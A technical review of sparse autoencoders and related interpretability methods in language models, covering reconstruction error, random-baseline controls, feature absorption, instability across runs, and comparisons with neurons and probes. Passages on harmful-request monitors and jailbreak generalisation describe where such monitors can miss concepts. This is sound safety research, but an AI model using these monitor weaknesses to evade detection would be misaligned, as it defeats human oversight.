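Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of the latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. In their tests without countermeasures, as many as 90% died. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's reading vector to equal its direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. They acknowledge that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still respond to more than one thing.

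The number of latents doesn't measure how many features a model has, because researchers choose it before training. Several latents can also share one feature, and a latent can capture only part of the feature it seems to represent.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and an explanation that uses only latents ignores whatever the reconstruction error, x − x̂, contains. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained.

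To find out how much the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct matters, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on the comparison. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the reconstruction kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP layer provides over setting its activations to zero. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 was 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream almost destroys a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the computing power needed to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was 10% of what GPT-4's own pretraining took.

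Larger SAEs leave less unexplained, but the improvement slows down. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where *n* is the number of latents:

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 *n*^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continued, no number of latents would bring the figure below 18.6%. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured, so it isn't proven, but Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their results.

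Some of the error comes from the SAE itself, through shrinkage, dead latents and features too rare to get their own latent. Some may come from the model, if it stores information in ways that a few active directions can't capture. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activations predicted part of the error vector, so the error isn't just random noise. The average R² per coordinate ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across different SAEs. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same text as smaller ones.

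The error can also contain information the model needs. Shi and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits out of SAE latents for subject-verb agreement and included the error as an extra part of the model. Removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. So a dangerous concept could be present in the error even if no latent for it fires.

A smaller reconstruction error isn't always better, because squared error gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. In one SAE that Braun and colleagues (2024) examined, 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, yet resample ablation along it barely changed the model's output after the first token. Another SAE, which they trained to preserve the model's output and later activations, had only two latents near that direction.

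### Why an SAE would not explain the athlete lookup

The researchers who studied neuron L5N6045 in Pythia hadn't tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though some of them later worked on JumpReLU SAEs. They expected SAEs to clarify what the model represents about an athlete, but not how its layers look up the athlete's sport.

One argument about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) distinguishes an activation from the computation that produces it. An SAE trained before the lookup layers might have latents for "first name is Michael" and "surname is Jordan", and one trained after them might have a latent for "plays basketball". A very wide SAE might have a latent for Michael Jordan himself. But these latents would only describe the input and output of the lookup, and the steps in between would still run through the MLP neurons.

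If "plays basketball" had a neuron of its own, researchers could use that neuron's input weights and its single nonlinear function to explain how the model computes the feature. But if the feature is a direction spread over thousands of neurons, knowing the direction doesn't reduce the number of neurons they have to explain, because each one applies its nonlinear function to a different mixture of inputs and could in principle matter.

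SAEs could still have given a useful hint about where the lookup happens if a latent for the sport had suddenly appeared after layer 4. The team didn't expect such a jump, because the sport had become gradually easier for their probes to read from layer to layer. Nobody had tested this prediction on Pythia at the time, but the argument applies to any layer whose features are spread over many neurons.

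### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders are meant to avoid this problem by replacing the neurons. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Both use a few active latents from a large set. Because the transcoder substitutes for the layer's computation, researchers can trace a path through its latents instead of through thousands of neurons.

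Shi and colleagues set out the formula that makes this tracing easy, from work by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024). Suppose latent *i* in one layer has activation z_i and writes along direction D_i, and an active latent *j* in a later layer has the reading vector u_j. Then the direct contribution of latent *i* to latent *j*'s weighted sum is

z_i × (D_i · u_j)

If z_i is 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 0.8. Only z_i changes from prompt to prompt. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once to see which latents are connected in general. With SAEs, a path through an MLP layer passes through the layer's neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

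The formula describes the transcoder, so it is true of the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the layer accurately. It also doesn't show that latent *i* made latent *j* fire, because other contributions may have been enough to make *j* fire. Results conflict on whether transcoders are as accurate as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The paper introducing Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, reports that transcoders did worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each group may have tuned its own method better.

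Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which map how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. Their transcoders are cross-layer. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so a feature that persists through many layers doesn't have to be relearned at each. To make a graph, they replace the MLP layers with the transcoders, fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run, and add an error node wherever the transcoders' output differs from the real MLP output. The graph links the input tokens, active latents, error nodes and possible next tokens, with each link weighted by its contribution.

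On the prompt in question, this replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders get wrong, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right. A better measure is the share of influence from input to output that travels only through latents, without passing through an error node. In an 18-layer model, this share was 61% with 10 million cross-layer latents, compared with 37% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. Part of the improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so were less likely to include an error node.

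An attribution graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed. It can show that information about "Jordan" moved to the end of the prompt and what happened to it there, but not why the attention head attended to "Jordan". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even a faithful transcoder can explain a computation in an unhelpful way. Shi and colleagues describe an addition example in which the transcoder had a separate latent for each sum, like an entry in a lookup table. The researchers who reported it have proposed units that stand for whole operations instead, but that work is at an early stage. For memorised facts such as an athlete's sport, a transcoder may not be able to offer more than a list of separate entries.

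## Tests of sparse autoencoders against planted features and random baselines

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents with convincing labels without having found the model's features. Researchers can't check this directly on a language model because nobody has a list of its features, so they have used two kinds of control. They either build artificial activations from features they chose and see whether an SAE finds them, or randomize part of the SAE or the language model and see how much the scores fall.

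### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on the vectors, giving each one 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, which matched the true number of directions in total and per vector.

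In the more realistic version, the most common feature was present about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the planted features. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (a variant that trains nested groups of latents) recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

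An SAE can reconstruct well after finding few of the planted features partly because some features appear much more often than others. The most common 8% account for roughly 55% of all the times any feature is present. Latents that match no planted feature must also help, because when every feature was equally frequent, the three weaker SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In the same test, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

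So good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. We can't use the experiment to estimate what share of a language model's features SAEs miss, because the result depends heavily on the set-up. The experiment had twenty active features in 100 dimensions, which is very crowded. If each had a strength of 1, interference from the others would typically shift a reading that should be 1 by about 0.4. In an easier test with four independent features in 50 dimensions, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that an SAE recovered all four perfectly.

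The planted features were also independent of each other, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 between each feature and its nearest latent, depending on how many latents were active. The other three types scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

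The bias towards frequent features probably carries over to language models, since learning a feature that hardly ever appears reduces an SAE's squared error very little. Features for facts about particular athletes would be among the first that SAEs fail to learn.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare trained SAEs with SAEs that they had partly fixed at random values. Most tests used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. To test interpretability, they had a language model use a written description of each latent to predict which passages activate it. For sparse probing, they used the single best latent for each concept. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

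The causal editing test replaces the values of some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model's answer for the country Paris is in should then change to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there should stay French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The paper's headline figures are 0.87 for SAEs with random parts against 0.90 for trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These don't all come from the same random SAE, as the results for BatchTopK show:

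| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading vectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore improves these scores, but often by so little that a high score alone is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

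### What the random baselines leave open

The "random" SAEs could learn more than their name suggests. In the version that did best on editing, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it rotate by up to 37 degrees. A direction that rotates this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This learning can't fully explain the SAEs' scores, though. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which caps the similarity with such a feature at about 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

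Fixing the directions also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should fire. Interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire, so SAEs with random directions can do well on both. Fixing the reading vectors is a better control for these two tests. It lowered interpretability considerably, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

Some of the tests do little to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the random ones had little room to score lower. Sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 latents, and among so many, a few will separate any given concept fairly well by chance.

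Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right, because trained SAEs may have found many real features that the tests can't detect, or they may have found few, and the results are compatible with either. The results do mean that anyone who cites these scores as evidence for a new SAE should show how far it beats the random versions.

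### SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens. In the larger models, latents from the trained and random versions got similar scores. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

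The control suggests that an SAE can find latents that fire on "the" or on "goal" because even a network with random weights turns the same token into similar activations each time. The descriptions of these latents are correct, but they describe the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They say that SAEs may capture much more from trained models than from random ones, even though the average interpretability score doesn't reflect it. In the smallest models, the score did separate the two to some extent, which agrees with *Towards Monosemanticity*, where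 it distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general statistical argument from results like these. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that an explanation of a neural network is also an estimate from limited data. Researchers should therefore run the same method on networks that can't contain the mechanism and check that the real network gives a better result. With *B* such networks,

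p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 4 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty random networks can be enough to reach that level, since p is 1/21 if none of them does as well.

The paper applied this test to probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Much of the information about sentiment is already in the words, so the probes' accuracy isn't evidence that trained BERT represents sentiment, though it may well do so.

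The choice of random network matters too. One test of whether Pythia 160M represents the locations of places used a control that kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network. This comparison measures what the trained layers add, whereas randomising the token vectors as well would have measured the combined contribution of the token vectors and the layers.

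Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that a method has detected something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations could all pass. This is a practical problem for SAEs, because different SAEs divide the same activations into different latents.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital "L" and another for tokens starting with a lowercase "l". Splitting like this needn't be a problem, because both latents have clear labels and a researcher who wants to detect either case can combine them.

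Feature absorption is harder to notice. Take the word "short", and suppose the model represents it as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE can reconstruct this perfectly in two ways:

- It can use a latent for each direction, both with a value of 1. The L1 penalty is 2λ.
- It can use a single latent that points halfway between the two directions, with a value of √2. The penalty is about 1.41λ.

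Training favours using one latent for "short" instead of two. The "short" latent absorbs the general "starts with S" feature, so the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short" but still fires for "snake" and "sand". Training a TopK SAE also favours absorption, because it frees one of the *k* active latents for something else.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature appears only together with a more general one. They also found an example in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short"; a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

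To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers removed the "short" latent while Gemma named the first letter of "short". This affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first took the "starts with S" part out of the latent's direction.

Absorption can make both kinds of test from earlier sections misleading. The top examples of the "starts with S" latent all look right because the missing words never appear among them. Ablating that latent has no effect on "short", which could lead someone to conclude that the model doesn't use first letters there. Similarly, a "plays baseball" latent might not activate for Babe Ruth if the SAE had a separate latent for him, and a latent for harmful requests could miss the kinds of request common enough to have their own latents.

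Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity sometimes reduced absorption but didn't remove it.

### Different runs find different latents

Splitting makes it unclear which SAE size gives the right units, and according to Leask and colleagues (2025), there may be no right size. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that latents vary with SAE size and that latents from different SAEs can be merged, so they aren't canonical units of analysis. If so, whether a model has one feature for baseball or one for each league may depend on the SAE used to examine it.

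Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. The overlap between runs fell as they added latents or allowed more to be active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites their overlap for large SAEs as about 30% of latents. In its own SAEs, which had only 15 latents each, 93.3% of latents matched between seeds.

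Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual SAE latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the other runs, and longer training reduced this share only to about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more consistent, with under 1% of latents unstable, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

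The unstable latents can still reflect real features. When several features lie in the same plane, any two directions in that plane that aren't parallel can describe everything in it, so different runs may learn different pairs of latents for the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by planting 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

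In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable latents from one run also spanned roughly the same subspace as those from other runs. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since the subspace takes up about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way. But where one does, a claim about the whole subspace could hold across runs even if a claim about that latent would not.

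Stability across seeds also helps with the problem that Heap and colleagues raised. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. Retraining an SAE with a new seed is therefore a useful check on a latent before relying on it. However, it can't detect absorption, because the training objective rewards absorption in every run.

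### Do latents fire whenever the concept appears?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent activates on new text similar to the text known to activate it. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and asked for 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't use a written label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

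They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so the failures mostly weren't caused by flaws in the generated text.

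About 94% of the interpretable latents therefore passed a lenient version of the test. This is encouraging, but the test covered only the easier latents. The researchers had to exclude 79% of latents in SAEs of this size because they fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The new passages also imitate the old ones, so they wouldn't include the requests in slang that a weapons monitor might miss.

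Paraphrases are a harder test, because they keep the meaning but change the words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used them on TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Common latents nearly always stayed active. Latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active only about half to two thirds of the time, and the result depended on *k*, the number of latents the SAE may use at once:

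| *k* | Rare latents that stay active under paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Raising *k* improved reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of quality, but made rare latents less reliable. They became less reliable because scores near the cut-off are closer together when *k* is larger, so a small change in wording can push one latent out and let another in. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. An extra training term that keeps active latents ranked above their nearest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

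Some of these failures may be correct behaviour, because a latent that detects a particular word should turn off when the paraphrase drops that word. Many rare latents detect words or parts of words.

The two studies disagree about the effect of SAE width. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs had less sensitive latents on average, across seven types of SAE. In the paraphrase experiments, width made almost no difference when *k* was held fixed. But the largest SAE in the paraphrase study had only 12,288 latents, while those that Tian and colleagues took from Gemma Scope had 65,000 to a million. Absorption might lower sensitivity in very wide SAEs, since they have more narrow latents to do the absorbing.

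### Does removing a latent matter?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose latents with an unusually clear meaning, those that respond to a single word and its variants. They subtracted each latent's contribution from the residual stream, measured the change in the model's score for that word, and compared it with the effect of removing other latents that fire about as strongly. Removing the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE across five models.

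The researchers had picked latents whose directions resemble the word's own vector, so some effect on that word was likely. They repeated the test against other latents that resemble a word's vector equally closely, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. The effects were mostly small. For latents that respond to ordinary nouns, the score fell by an average of 0.06 logits, and only 13% of the latents changed it by more than 0.1. For latents that respond to numbers, the average fall was 0.52. These latents are therefore causally relevant, but "necessary" is a strong word for most of them.

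The effect of removing a latent also varies with the SAE. With SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, the rank of the latent's word in a direct readout of the same layer stayed within twice its original value after removal for 96% to 98% of latents, so other latents evidently carry the same information. With Gemma Scope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, this was true of only 62% to 71%. Part of the gap could come from the difference in language models, but effects on later layers also differed when Cho and colleagues compared two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models, using latents for the same 627 words. A finding that the model depends on a latent may therefore not hold for the matching latent in another SAE.

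Single-word latents are the simplest kind and made up at most about 1.5% of a layer's width in the models tested. For latents in general, the best evidence comes from the seed experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of removing random sets of stable latents, those that reappear from run to run, from GPT-2's reconstructed activations. For comparison, they removed four times as many unstable latents, because those fire less often. Removing the stable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much more, so stable latents matter more to the model's output, at least in groups. The experiment doesn't show what any individual latent contributes or whether its label describes that contribution.

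## Neurons, learned features and labelled directions on the same tasks

Absorption and unstable latents are reasons to give up SAEs only if another technique works better. The two obvious alternatives are neurons, which respond to unrelated things, and directions trained on labelled examples, which are limited by the quality of the labels. Since 2024, several groups have compared these techniques on the same tasks.

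### Circuits built from neurons

Recent work on circuits has mostly used SAE latents or transcoders, on the assumption that a circuit made of neurons would be far too large to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, so that the other verb form is correct. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

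They estimated every unit's effect on the logit difference between the two verbs and put the highest-scoring units in the circuit. Then they set all other units of the same kind to their averages and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference that survives. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should disappear. They call this test completeness, but it is easier to pass than the one Wang and colleagues used, which removes many different subsets.

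About 200 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size. The attention layers ran normally throughout, so these neurons aren't the whole mechanism.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices, one of which is where to measure. Previous work had measured the MLP layer's output, after the output weights (the "down-projection") have mixed all the activations together. The coordinates of that output aren't neurons in the sense used in this report, because the nonlinear function acts before the mixing. Measuring the activations before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller, so much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from comparing them with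 MLP outputs instead of neurons.

The other choice is how to score each neuron. With integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes, neurons still required somewhat larger circuits than latents. A method called RelP closed the gap with a single backward pass. RelP replaces the model with a simplified version that is accurate for the current prompt. It holds constant the attention patterns, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor by which each neuron's nonlinear function scales its input. A neuron's score is then

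(a − a′) × (slope of the logit difference with respect to a, in the simplified model)

where a is its activation on the sentence and a′ its activation on the partner sentence.

RelP needs a further correction for Llama's neurons because they multiply two weighted sums together. Suppose the sums are 3x and 2x, so their product is 6x². When x is 1, the product is 6 but its slope is 12. Multiplying the slope by x would give the input a contribution of 12, twice the neuron's output. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the contributions add up to the neuron's output.

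Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the neurons and measured faithfulness on the original model, so errors in the simplification can't inflate the result. Neurons also did well when they chose the circuits without using partner sentences. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, though, neurons only came close to SAE latents, so the claim that the two are equally sparse is best supported for Llama.

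A circuit with few neurons can still need many connections. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 to get just over 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether such neurons have understandable roles by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had already used attribution graphs to study the same question in another model, and had found features for the intermediate step, Texas.

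RelP picked out 257 neurons. Using automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the researchers selected by hand 23 that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Anthropic's account, even though the model and the kind of unit are different.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the six "state" neurons did not change the top answer, so this test does not support their supposed role.

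Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron was also enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 similar questions. This effect is much larger than anyone has shown for L5N6045, and it holds for many states.

The neurons match their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The description of one "say Austin" neuron refers to words ending in "un". This matters little on a prompt that mentions only Dallas, but someone who used the "Dallas" neurons to find text about Dallas would mostly find text about other places. The hand-picked account also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers had already excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits.

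### What a small circuit leaves untested

The agreement result concerns causal relevance on a narrow set of sentences. Arora and colleagues did not test whether each neuron's label holds on all text. Neuron 1 in the earlier two-neuron example would belong in a baseball circuit even though it responds more strongly to page headings.

Short template sentences are also an unusually easy test for neurons that several features share. Few features are present at once, so they interfere little, and a polysemantic neuron can behave as if it had one meaning. The same 200 neurons might do worse on a long document where many of their other features are active.

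The result doesn't count against superposition either. The circuits only had to separate singular from plural, and 200 neurons is a lot for a single distinction. Some of them have different functions. Neurons active at the noun tend to track its number, and those active just before the verb tend to track the verb form. But a feature spread over dozens of neurons could also produce a circuit of this size.

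SAE circuits have the same gap, because the researchers tested them on the same sentences. The comparison still shows that producing a small circuit is not enough to justify using an SAE. Neurons need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include the error as an additional unit. Arora and colleagues reasonably ask researchers who propose new methods for learning features to report a comparison with MLP neurons.

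### Reading a concept from activations

For monitoring, whether a detector works on new text matters more than the size of a circuit. SAEs could plausibly help with this. If their latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe that combines a few latents should need less training data than one that can use any direction, and should be less easily misled by accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. One task was to identify from an athlete's name whether they played basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

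The study compared two imaginary researchers, one who could choose only among the five baselines and one who could also choose SAE probes. Each picked the method that did best on validation data, and their choices were then compared on separate test data. This avoids the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score.

With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. SAE probes did not improve average performance when training data was scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with some training labels flipped at random, an SAE probe again had no advantage over logistic regression.

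On eight tasks where the test text was a different kind from the training text, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on a French translation, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Another latent identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The first latent needs a narrower label and the second a different one, and neither fault would show up in the probe's score on ordinary test data.

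Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. They let the probe use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, rather than only its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also gave the baselines a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. The advantage on the biology task may therefore have come partly from a weak baseline, although they couldn't check this on the original dataset.

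Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to real monitoring, detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on requests that used some jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capitals, so detecting dangerous words wasn't enough to classify every prompt correctly.

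An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts. Some of the information was already missing from the reconstruction, so a poor choice of latents can't be the whole explanation. They don't know why it was missing. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent that the model has, or the model may have no such single concept, in which case the probe is combining many other concepts.

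After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They did not call SAEs useless, and they noted that the success of linear probes, which need little compute, is good news for monitoring.

### Steering towards a concept

A method that detects a concept well can be poor at changing what a model does. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities for the same concepts, using two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write examples with and without each concept.

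For detection, a method had to distinguish held-out text that contained the concept from text that didn't, some of which used a related word in another sense. For steering, it had to make Gemma bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero gives 0. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept using half the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

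| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
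| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is one of the simplest supervised methods. It takes the average activations on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat SAE latents at both tasks. The ranking of the methods for detection changed little when only about 1% of the text contained the concept, a rate closer to that of ordinary text.

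The two SAE rows help explain the weak detection result. Using labelled examples to choose the latent, instead of relying on its published label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. So a latent that detected the concept well often existed, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. However, a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.914.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. We would expect a result like this if a feature's reading vector differs from its writing vector. For the same reason, a direction that steers well may be a poor detector.

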